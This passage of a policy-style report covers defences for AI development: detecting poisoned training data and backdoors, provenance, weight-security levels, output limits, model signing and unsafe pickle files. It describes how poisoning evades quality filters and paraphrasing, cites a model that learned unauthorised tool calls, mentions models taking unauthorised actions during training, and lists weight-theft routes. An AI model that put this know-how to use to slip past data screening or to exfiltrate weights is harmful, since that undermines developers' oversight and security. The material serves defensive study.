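Throwing away a million clean documents removes only 0.1% of the dataset, which is usually acceptable. But reading them all, at a minute per document, would take one person about eight years of full-time work. The developer also can learn almost nothing from the number of flags about whether an attack took place, since a dataset with no poison in it would produce about a million flags as well.

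The 125 documents that the weaker filter leaves may or may not be enough for an attack, since Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250. An attacker who expects a filter can also plant more. To get 250 documents through, the attacker needs to plant 500 if the filter catches half and 25,000 if it catches 99%. The better filter makes the attack much harder, though still possible, because the attacker needs a hundred times as many documents as with no filter.

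These calculations assume that each poisoned document has the same chance of being caught. In practice, documents from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a filter is likely to catch nearly all of them or nearly none. If the filter is public, the attacker can find out which by testing the documents on it.

The NSA and its partners also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. Results that Souly and colleagues published five months later suggest that this would do little against backdoors, though it may still help against general damage.

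### How well do detection methods work?

Developers of language models already filter web data for quality, but these filters rarely separate poisoned text from clean text. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments.

Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's output through reproductions of four public filtering pipelines. They counted by hand and found defects in 66.5% of its code samples, such as broken logic or misuse of a real programming interface. But 93.6% of the code passed the pipeline used for StarCoder2, an open dataset and model for programming, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. This test shows what would happen if someone uploaded the code to public repositories, which one tool already does automatically.

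About 51% of Poison Fountain's text passed the pipeline for C4, a well-known web dataset, compared with 13% for FineWeb's pipeline and 0.1% for DCLM-baseline's. Most of the rejections came from a rule that discards text in which too many words contain no letters. That rule rejected genuine technical documentation even more often, so the low figures don't show that the pipelines recognised the errors. A page's format mattered more than its accuracy. In a copy of one tarpit's pages, ending each paragraph with a full stop raised the share that passed FineWeb's filters from 16.4% to 91.9%.

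Filters for poisoned data often flag examples with high perplexity, meaning text that the model predicts poorly. This fails when the poison has lower perplexity than the clean data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers planted poison in data meant to improve a model's benchmark scores, then tested a perplexity filter on it. With false alarms limited to 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in two others, which is less than flagging 5% of the examples at random would have caught.

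A related method discards examples on which the model makes large errors during training. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on a model fine-tuned with 10,000 examples, 1% of which were poisoned to make it refuse certain requests. Discarding the half with the largest errors removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as discarding half at random would. Refusing is easier to learn than writing a proper answer, so the poisoned examples didn't produce unusually large errors.

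Other tests had more encouraging results. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier rated every poisoned document as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise the documents. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a new filter for datasets that combine text with other media such as images. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught an average of 98.4% of the poison and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean data. The best earlier filter in the comparison caught 46.9% and wrongly flagged 23.0%.

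If TraceGuard performed equally well on the billion documents in the example above, it would leave only four poisoned ones but discard 54 million clean ones. A developer with plenty of web text might accept that loss, but it would matter more in a fine-tuning dataset that experts had written by hand.

### Can a language model do the checking?

Language models can read far more data than people can, so several groups have used them to inspect training data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, detected poisoned examples with high precision (most of its flags were correct), even when those examples made up a small share of the data.

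Screening worked much worse in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026). The researchers gave a Claude Haiku model a 1% sample of transcripts from a training run in which another model had learned to make unauthorised calls to a tool. With the best of several prompts, Haiku flagged 22 transcripts and was right about one. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 transcripts and was wrong every time. The calls looked like legitimate tool use, and neither Haiku nor Llama Guard was specifically looking for them. The researchers thought a reviewer looking for odd tool calls would probably have found them.

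A language model used to screen training data also missed poisoned examples in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026). The study mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset, then tested three anomaly detectors and the language model, which judged quality and safety. Most configurations found no poison because the poisoned examples read like ordinary questions and answers on the topic.

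Such results may differ partly because the share of poison differs. The diluted datasets in the Narrow Secret Loyalty study were still between 3% and 12.5% poison. At a share of 3.125%, about 97% of the imaginary filter's flags would be correct, compared with one in 4,000 in the earlier example. Inspecting individual deliveries of data therefore makes more sense than searching for a few hundred documents in a billion. One contractor's delivery of fine-tuning examples is small enough to read, and if that contractor is dishonest or compromised, the share of poison in it may be high.

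Developers can also have a model rewrite the data to try to destroy hidden patterns. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims, which is unsurprising because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

Rewriting training data can fail to remove poison even when the text has no visible claim to preserve. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack adapted from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from text that another model wrote even though the text never mentions them. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. The paper reports that defenders can't filter out the poison even when they know exactly how the attacker inserted it. It recommends also examining the model's internals and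 auditing the model after training.

The NSA and its partners call filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods. Later evidence supports them. Filtering makes attacks harder, but a filtered dataset may still be poisoned, so developers still need to test the finished model. The Profile recommends repeating these tests whenever a model is retrained or gains new data sources (PW.8.2).

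### Can provenance help where filters fail?

A poisoned document may look normal, so its source can be a better warning than its content. Zhang and colleagues archived three poison and tarpit sources, and note that Reddit users had disclosed all of them. A developer could collect such disclosures and block the addresses.

However, this method can miss a lot. The same researchers found another 4,353 archived documents on two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, a tarpit program. These made up 88.5% of all the tool output they found in the archive, but a blocklist built only from the Reddit posts in their data would have missed them, because no post disclosed either site. Someone who looked up the program's developer might have found both sites quickly, so this mainly shows that developers need more than one source of warnings.

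Poisoned data can also come from an ordinary website. When a website owner forwards crawlers to Poison Fountain, the false text appears under the owner's own domain. A record of the domain and download time will be accurate, but it won't show that the text came from somewhere else. The NSA and its partners recommend content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits. These can help establish who made a file, but not whether its contents are true.

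Graf and colleagues suggest more targeted uses of provenance. Text extraction software could remove comments or filter them separately from the article. Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. These ideas are plausible, but the group did not test how much poisoning they would prevent. The methods also would not stop false text that the website's owner supplied.

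### Guarding the data and keeping the evidence

Once a dataset has passed the checks, it still has to reach the training run unchanged. For this period, Booth and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring the data's integrity and, if the data isn't public, its confidentiality (PS.1.2). Even a developer's copy of a public dataset needs protection from tampering. Under PO.5.1, sensitive data should be stored only in environments and locations that the organisation has approved, which excludes, for example, a data scientist's personal laptop.

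The Profile also suggests keeping the data securely for future reference, if feasible. A note under RV.3.1 explains that investigators may need the original data to find out why a model misbehaves. If a backdoor appears two years after training, investigators can use a manifest to identify which files the developer used, but they need the files themselves to look for the trigger.

Keeping everything conflicts somewhat with other security goals, since an old archive is more data that could be stolen. The NSA guidance includes secure deletion when an organisation disposes of storage devices, and allows for deleting material that is no longer relevant. A reasonable compromise might be to keep small fine-tuning datasets whole. For an unchanged public dataset, the developer could keep only the manifest and version number, as long as someone else reliably stores the files.

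PS.3.2 recommends tracking which models were trained on medical records, payment details or other personal information. The organisation should then decide whether to limit use of those models to people already cleared to see that data. Limiting access makes sense because a model can sometimes repeat parts of its training data.

The developer should keep evidence of the checks so far, such as the dataset attestations mentioned under PO.3.3. A useful attestation would identify the exact version of the dataset by the hash of its manifest, name the checks, the date and the person responsible, and list the data of unknown origin. A customer could not verify a general statement that the company "takes data integrity seriously".

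The Profile lists telling outsiders where the data came from only as a consideration (PS.3.2.C1), so a developer could follow every recommendation in the document and still keep its sources secret. Secrecy helps security somewhat, because an attacker who doesn't know a model's sources has to guess which sites to poison. Graf and colleagues point out that open datasets reveal both their sources and their filtering tools. But disclosure lets other people notice a compromised source and warn everyone who used it. A developer who wants both benefits could disclose broad categories of sources to the public and exact sources to customers or auditors under confidentiality terms.

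### Adding hostile examples on purpose

PW.3.3 is unusual because it calls for adding adversarial samples to the data. These are inputs designed to make a model fail, such as a request that disguises its purpose or a document with hidden instructions. The developer pairs them with the right responses in training so that the model learns to resist them, and uses adversarial samples in testing to check whether it does.

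If someone mistakenly pairs a disguised harmful request with a helpful answer, training will make the model more likely to give that answer. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned this kind of data. For this reason, Booth and colleagues recommend both a process for testing such samples and guardrails on their use. A developer could store the samples apart from other data, give them their own manifest and have a second person check the responses. The samples used for testing should also differ from those used for training, because a model could otherwise pass by learning the particular examples without learning to resist similar attacks.

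### New data and data drift

Many developers retrain their models because the inputs a model receives in use gradually become different from those it learned from. The NSA and its partners call this data drift. For example, a malware detector will get worse as criminals write new kinds of malware. The Profile largely excludes the operation of finished systems, so it offers little guidance on drift.

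As a rule of thumb, the agencies treat slow changes in performance as a sign of drift and abrupt ones as a sign of an attack on the model. This may help catch crude attacks, but it would miss most backdoors, since they don't affect routine test scores. A patient attacker could also add bad data slowly enough that the change looks like drift.

Retraining to correct drift creates a new opportunity for poisoning, especially if the new data includes user feedback. The agencies say that this data needs the same security standards as the original training data. Careful checks on the first dataset don't protect the next version if an organisation trains it on unchecked user ratings.

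### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Developers also filter training data to stop a model from learning dangerous skills. The tools can be similar to those used for security, but developers use security filters to find material that would let an attacker control the model, and knowledge filters to find material that would help a user do harm. An accurate article on how to exploit software flaws doesn't threaten the model's integrity, but a poisoned recipe page might, even though it contains no dangerous knowledge.

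Filtering out dangerous knowledge is easier than detecting backdoors in one respect, because most people who write such material aren't trying to hide its subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed documents related to biological threats from pretraining data. A simple list of suspicious terms let them pass about 92% of the documents without further review, and a small classifier examined the rest. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. A list of terms would do little to detect a backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know.

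A few hundred documents that a knowledge filter misses will probably teach a model little that it couldn't learn elsewhere, whereas a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough for an attack. Removing the obvious material doesn't guarantee that a model will lack a skill, though, since it may learn the skill from related material.

To limit misuse of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. The company announced the model in October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

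The test was demanding. It included recently disclosed flaws in the Linux kernel, and the model had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot had removed security data from two later stages of training, mid-training and reinforcement learning, but kept general coding tasks.

Kimi K3, the older model on which K3.1 Pro builds, had solved only 33.3%. The released version therefore gained almost 48 percentage points over K3 despite the cuts, and the removed material would have added only another 9.5 points. Most of the improvement in hacking apparently came from training that made the model better at programming in general, which Moonshot could hardly remove without giving up the model's main purpose.

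## How should model weights and training systems be protected?

Training turns data and computing time into model weights, a set of files that would fit on a few hard drives. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research nonprofit RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights pays only the much smaller cost of running the model, which was under half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $7 per million words.

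### What a thief gains

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log requests, block dangerous ones and close accounts. None of this works against a thief who runs a copy elsewhere and strips out its safeguards. The thief still needs suitable computers and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

A developer can't recall stolen model weights, because the thief can copy the files and pass them on. By 2024, at least one leading model had leaked permanently, and RAND judged that a second arguably had too. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

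Outsiders can also misuse a model without having its weights. According to the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Such access is serious, but a developer who discovers it can cut it off.

A competitor might instead imitate a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This method, called distillation, produces new weights that reproduce some of the original's behaviour, and the imitator has to pay for the training. Guarding the weight files does not prevent distillation, because the competitor gets the answers through the normal service. The developer has to monitor or limit queries, for example by capping the number from one account. A company that says a rival "stole" its model may be describing distillation rather than theft of the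 weights.

### What the Profile recommends for weights

Two high-priority tasks deal directly with weights. In the SSDF, PS.1.1 means storing code so that only authorised people, tools and services can access it. Booth and colleagues extend it to models, weights and training pipelines. PS.1.3 covers protecting weights and configuration parameters from unauthorised access and changes. The table shows the main items from these tasks and from PO.5, the task group on development environments.

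| Measure | Item | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to what each job requires | PS.1.1.R2, PS.1.3.R3, PO.5.1.R3 | Recommendation |
| Permit only indirect access to weights | PS.1.1.R4 | Recommendation |
| Prevent all human access to weights | PS.1.1.C1 | Consideration |
| Store reward models apart from AI models and data | PS.1.1.R3 | Recommendation |
| Keep weights apart from training data | PS.1.3.R1 | Recommendation |
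| Add protections in proportion to risk, such as encryption or air gaps | PS.1.3.R4 | Recommendation |
| Do all model development in approved environments | PS.1.1.C2 | Consideration |
| Isolate execution environments from each other | PO.5.1.C1 | Consideration |
| Continuously monitor weights, training activity and the systems that host models | PS.1.3.R2, PO.5.1.R4, PO.5.3.R1 | Recommendation |

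The first row is the principle of least privilege. An engineer who designs the chat window, for instance, doesn't need access to the weights. Researchers who study the model can usually send questions to a service that runs it and returns answers or measurements without letting them open the files.

Preventing all human access to the weights would go further. People could presumably still query the model, but automated processes would handle all work on the weights, including backups and transfers. The Profile lists this only as a consideration.

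A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and the training program then adjusts the weights to favour answers with high scores. An intruder who altered the reward model could change how the finished model behaves without directly editing its weights or training data. If the developer stores the reward model separately from the weights and training data, one stolen password is less likely to give an intruder access to all three.

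PS.1.3.R4 gives five examples of additional protection: encryption, hashes, digital signatures, multi-party authorisation and air-gapped environments. Multi-party authorisation means at least two people must approve an action, such as exporting the weights. An air-gapped environment has no connection to outside networks. Hashes and signatures reveal tampering but don't prevent copying. Encryption stops someone without the key from reading the weights on a stolen drive. However, the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls that computer may be able to read them.

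### Protecting the training environment

The SSDF already recommends that organisations separate and protect their development environments (PO.5.1, high priority). For AI, Booth and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring activity in training pipelines and changes to the model registry, the catalogue where an organisation keeps its model versions. They also recommend limiting how much each person can use a model during development.

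Another recommendation is to search continuously for plaintext secrets, which are passwords or access keys stored as readable text. If a researcher pastes the key to the weight storage into a shared notebook, anyone who can open the notebook can reach the weights, even if they are not on the official access list.

The Profile gives less advice on protecting staff computers. PO.5.2 covers the machines of designers, developers and testers, but it has medium priority and no additions for AI. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights. A recommendation to develop models only in approved environments would have addressed this more directly, but the Profile lists the practice only as a consideration.

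PO.5.3 calls for monitoring every part of the development environment that hosts a model or related resources, with alerts when activity passes a risk threshold set by each organisation. An alert might go off when an account that normally reads a few megabytes a day starts reading an entire set of weights.

The suspicious activity may also come from the model. In October 2026, the NSA (2026), NIST and other agencies published voluntary practices to prepare for and handle incidents in which a model takes unauthorised actions during training or evaluation.

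### How much protection is enough?

In PS.1.3.R4, the Profile leaves each organisation to decide how much protection is proportionate to its risks, and a company under commercial pressure may settle for too little. RAND's 2024 report offers a more definite scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attacker it should withstand. The scale is based on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere.

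| Level | Attacker | Approximate size of one operation | Some measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Restricted interfaces to the weights, multi-party authorisation |
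| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

Insiders are in the same class as crime syndicates because they already have access, even though they have much less money and expertise. The attackers at SL4 and SL5 also have state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

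Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, but RAND makes a weaker claim about the protection at the top. It says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim an SL5 system thwarts most of its attackers. RAND did not intend the lists of measures as a complete standard or a compliance scheme.

RAND's scheme lists compliance with the SSDF as one of many measures at SL2, so a developer that follows the SSDF has not necessarily reached SL2. Even SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders. The examples in recommendation PS.1.3.R4 are spread across almost the whole scale. Best-effort encryption belongs to SL1, multi-party authorisation to SL3 and a completely isolated network to SL5. A customer should therefore ask a developer that claims to follow the recommendation which attackers its measures are meant to stop.

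RAND identified 38 attack methods that could help someone steal model weights. They include exploiting software flaws, using stolen passwords, bribery, extortion, planting job applicants and armed break-ins. Eight are probably feasible only for the attackers at SL4 and SL5, and a company that plans for criminals may never consider them. Strong defences against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defences elsewhere. For example, protecting the main copy of the weights well is of little use if a second copy sits on a poorly guarded test server.

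The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their views on the highest levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop everyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore informed judgements, and nobody has tested them against the attackers they describe. RAND's study covered only theft and imitation, so it excluded intruders who change the weights to plant a backdoor, a threat that falls under PS.1.3.

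RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier scheme. It keeps the five kinds of attacker but renames the levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", so "SL3" in an older document corresponds to "WSL3". It also adds a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, for the techniques and design knowledge that make models better.

### Limiting what can leave the building

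Frontier model weights take up terabytes, so limiting how much data can leave a data centre makes them harder to steal. If only 10 gigabytes leave over the network, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way, whatever method they used. *Securing AI Model Weights* places hardware-enforced limits on output at SL4. The limit belongs in hardware because an intruder who takes over the software could switch off a software limit.

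An illustrative example shows the effect. One terabyte is 8,000,000,000,000 bits. If a thief could use the whole outgoing connection, copying that much would take

8,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

at 100 megabits a second, and

8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days

at one megabit a second. At the faster rate, a theft that began on Friday evening could be over before anyone returned on Monday. At the slower one, the security team would have three months to notice it.

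Legitimate users share the same connection. If a token takes up about four bytes, one megabit a second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 people at once if each receives 50 tokens a second. This might suit a model that only the company's own researchers use, but not a public chatbot with millions of users.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes compressing the model's answers, since ordinary language generally compresses much better than weights. The developer could then set a stricter limit without cutting off as many users. The paper also suggests giving the most capable models the strictest limits. These models would send only very short answers to questions from a less capable model, which would write the full text for the user.

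RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal use, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. They may have disagreed partly because they were picturing different models, since a limit that easily protects a huge internal model could severely disrupt normal use of a small public one. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) state in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a nonprofit task force, that the weights must be much larger than the outputs that need to leave, or the developer will need other controls.

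Even a well-chosen limit leaves several dangers:

- A thief may not need to send files of the original size. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), compression can significantly shorten the time needed to copy weights out.
- The limit delays a theft but does not end it, so someone still has to watch the traffic and respond.
- It has no effect on a person who carries a drive out of the building, or on copies stored elsewhere.
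- A competitor can still collect permitted answers and use them for distillation.
- A limit on outgoing data doesn't prevent an intruder from altering the weights.
- Valuable design knowledge may be small enough to pass on in a conversation.

The last danger is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues created a separate scale. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who understands such an improvement can explain it in conversation or pick it up from a glimpse of a screen. A rival who learned it would still have to train a model, but could do so more cheaply.

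### What it costs researchers

Strict security slows research. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to perhaps the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Restricted interfaces ease the conflict between security and research because they let many researchers work with a model without being able to copy it.

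The draft by Thiergart and colleagues shows what daily work could look like at the highest security level. It places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that is itself cut off from the outside. Training and research on the model's internal workings take place there, and the enclave's computers run only code that has been tested and digitally signed. A researcher would therefore have to get a new script tested and signed before using it in an experiment on the weights.

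Each enclave also has to fit in one physical facility. Transfers above the output limit must travel on encrypted physical media, which for a terabyte would be much faster than sending it at one megabit a second. These rules are a serious problem for a developer who wants to train one model across several data centres, because the sites normally exchange updates over a network throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They suggest exchanging updates once a day on physical media for one kind of training, but call the idea speculative.

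Protecting design knowledge is likely to disrupt work even more, because it involves people's conversations and documents as well as files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little extra burden at the first two levels of their scale and noticeable constraints at the third. The top two levels would probably change how a company operates, through isolated offices, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

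A company that accepts these costs alone may fall behind competitors who don't. Anthropic used this argument when it revised its safety policy in February 2026. The research organisation GovAI reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the new version recommends RAND's SL4 for the whole industry, and that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

### Which level do frontier models need?

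RAND's 2024 report deliberately left this open, since the answer depends on what a model can do and who would want it. Several later proposals are more specific. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues for protection roughly equivalent to SL4 or higher for models that a company uses internally and that pose more risk than its leading public model. These models include versions without safeguards, which companies keep for testing and research and which a thief could use without having to remove any safeguards. The commentary estimates that frontier companies are at about SL3 today but gives no source.

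Thiergart and colleagues reserve SL5 mainly for companies close to fully automating AI research. A rival state could use a stolen model from such a company to build better ones, so it would have a strong reason to spend heavily on the theft. Their task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might build its own successors within one or two years. If the shorter estimate is right, companies could need SL5 before they can reach it.

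The published proposals therefore point to SL4 for the most capable or dangerous models now and SL5 for those that can automate AI research. They are not a consensus, since most come from people who work on weight security and some of RAND's experts believed that SL3 measures were enough.

### Which level can developers reach?

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time and expected developers to need help from the national security community. However, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that organisations can already use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. The design includes data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. Because these facilities have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

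Training at SL5 is harder, because developers change their software constantly and bring in large amounts of outside data. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires automated screening and human review of that data, but they acknowledge that no available method reliably detects content planted by a sophisticated attacker. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government involvement.

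Current chips are also an obstacle. Many of RAND's experts saw confidential computing as the next major step. It keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the hardware, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the weights. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology promising but not ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depended on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and commercial designs did not account for physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to approach chip makers well before then.

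*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to speed up this work. The programme would cover hardware, software, staff and buildings so that SL5 is available if the country needs it.

NIST has also begun work outside the Profile. In July 2026 it published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which examines threats and security gaps in the facilities that train and run models. The legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft's recommendations as basic. The agenda for a workshop NIST (2026) held the same month lists talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and on the task force's SL5 draft. The SL5 draft consists of additions to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already use. These efforts could eventually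 supply the detail that PS.1.3 lacks.

### When the weights are public

RAND excludes models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, because guarding one copy of a public file does not keep it secret. Similarly, PS.1.3.R2 of the Profile recommends monitoring the confidentiality of weights only for closed models.

The same item recommends monitoring the integrity of all models, which matters at least as much when the weights are public. If an intruder alters the files before release or on the server that hosts them, everyone who downloads them from there gets the altered model.

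A developer who plans to publish a model also has a reason to keep the weights secret until then. Final tests may show that the model is too dangerous to release, and after a leak the developer could no longer withhold it. Once the weights are published, the developer can't restrict access or force users to install a safer version. The developer therefore has to reduce the model's dangerous abilities before publication, as Moonshot did when it removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

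## How can a finished or acquired model be checked and repaired?

Many organisations that use AI models did not train them. In the earlier example, a hospital bought a note-taking assistant from a software firm, which had built it on a laboratory's model. Suppose now that the laboratory publishes the model's weights and the firm fine-tunes them to summarise medical consultations. If the laboratory's model has a hidden fault, the hospital may be the first to suffer, although it knows the least about how the laboratory made the model.

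The Profile suggests considering an existing model before creating a new one (PW.4.1). The SSDF explains that reusing software whose security someone has already checked tends to introduce fewer flaws than writing it again. This applies to a model only if someone has checked its security.

### Who does what

One sensible division of the Profile's tasks in this example would be:

| Stage | Organisation | Tasks | Evidence to pass on |
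|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Laboratory | Sign the files (PS.2.1), archive the release (PS.3.1), record its provenance (PS.3.2) | Signature, training documentation, list of components |
| Acquisition | Firm | Verify the model's integrity, provenance and security (PW.4.4) | Record of the checks |
| Integration | Firm | Handle inputs and outputs safely (PW.5.1), scan and test the changed model (PW.7.2, PW.8.2), sign the new version (PS.2.1) | Test results, new signature |
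| Purchase | Hospital | Check the firm's evidence and test the product (PW.4.4) | Acceptance report |
| Use | All three | Report and respond to flaws (RV.1, RV.2) | Notices, corrected versions |

At the integration stage, the firm has some of the same duties as the laboratory, because fine-tuning creates a new set of weights. As with training data, a high-priority check (PW.4.4) depends on records that have only medium priority. A laboratory that did the high-priority tasks first could therefore leave its customers with little to verify.

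The acquirer-supplier agreement that Booth and colleagues suggest needs specific promises. A promise to "follow SP 800-218A" would be hard to enforce, since the Profile lets organisations omit items. It would be much easier to check whether someone had kept a promise to verify the laboratory's signature before every update and send the hospital the result within five days.

If the model's weights are open, the firm may have no contract with the laboratory. It downloads the files under a standard licence, which usually disclaims any warranty. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators they had no commercial agreement with any of the Chinese developers whose models they used. The hospital's contract with the firm should therefore also cover the laboratory's tasks. For each task, the firm can supply the laboratory's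 published evidence, do an equivalent check or admit that the evidence doesn't exist.

### How model signing works

PS.2.1 recommends that producers supply hashes or digital signatures for a model and its components, artifacts and documentation. An intruder who replaces the model can easily replace a hash posted beside it, but forging a signature also requires the producer's secret key or control of its signing account.

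A published model is usually a folder containing the weights, configuration settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens the model processes. Changing any of these can change the model's behaviour, so a signature on the weights alone is not enough.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry initiative of the Linux Foundation, has a specification for signing a model's whole folder, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). It works with any file format and model size. As OpenSSF describes it, the producer's software lists every file with its hash, much like a manifest for training data, and the producer signs the list. The producer publishes the list and signature with the model in a small separate file. The recipient's software checks the files against the list, then checks the signature and the signer's identity.

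The producer can sign a model with a public and private key pair, with a certificate, or through Sigstore, a free signing service. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes Sigstore's "keyless" option. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a company email account, and the service issues a short-lived certificate that links the signature to that account. The producer has no permanent key to guard, but anyone who takes over the account can sign models in the producer's name.

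The recipient has to know whose signature to expect. IBM's instructions for verifying its Granite models give the exact email address that should appear as the signer. Someone else could alter a Granite model, sign the altered copy under another address and offer it for download. That signature would be mathematically valid, so a recipient who didn't check the address might accept the copy.

The original signature no longer matches the files after fine-tuning, or after the weights are converted to a more compact number format, even if the converted model behaves almost identically. The firm should verify the laboratory's signature before changing anything, then sign its own version and record the hash of the original. PS.2.1 also recommends signatures for model changes. The hospital can check the firm's signature directly, but usually has to rely on the firm's records to link that version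 to the laboratory's original.

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. Like a hash manifest, it can't reveal earlier poisoning, so a laboratory may sign a backdoored model without knowing it.

The security company HiddenLayer, which helped build the signing tool, reports that NVIDIA's and Google's model hubs are adopting the standard.

### Recording what went into the model

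PS.3.1 covers archiving each release with the information needed to verify it. For AI, Booth and colleagues add documentation of the entire training process and the reasons for choosing the model. PS.3.2 extends provenance records to the model's components and derivatives, including the libraries, frameworks and pipelines used in training. Under PW.6.2, the producer might also record the versions of its build tools. If researchers later discover a flaw in a training library, the producer can use these records to identify which of its models are affected.

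An AI bill of materials records much of this information in a form that software can search. It lists the data, models and software used to make a product. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, can also describe models and datasets. In the example, the firm's list would include the exact version of the laboratory's model, the medical dataset used for fine-tuning and the software libraries. If the laboratory later withdrew that version, the hospital could search its lists and find the note-taking assistant, even if the product's name didn't mention the model.

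PS.3.2 also mentions Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework for recording how a build took place. A bill of materials might identify a dataset, while an SLSA record identifies the process that turned it into a model. Both need to be signed separately or included in the signed manifest, since otherwise an intruder could rewrite them.

Even a signed bill of materials is only the producer's account. If the producer leaves out the model it built its product on, the list may look complete, and the signature will prove only that the producer wrote it. To find the omission, an outside auditor would have to compare the list with the producer's internal records.

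### Model files that run code

A model's weights are numbers, but the file that holds them may also contain instructions. Saving a model to a file is called serialisation. Many older models use pickle, Python's general-purpose format, which stores steps for rebuilding objects in memory. Those steps can include calls to almost any function on the computer.

An attacker can therefore add a step that runs any command as soon as someone loads the file. The command might copy passwords or install remote-access software on the firm's computers. The model could still work normally, so testing its answers wouldn't reveal the attack.

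Safer formats such as safetensors store only a description of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies them into memory without running any code from the file, which removes the main danger, though a bug in the loading program could still create a vulnerability. Some models also come with separate Python files that the user must run, and a safe weight format doesn't make those files safe.

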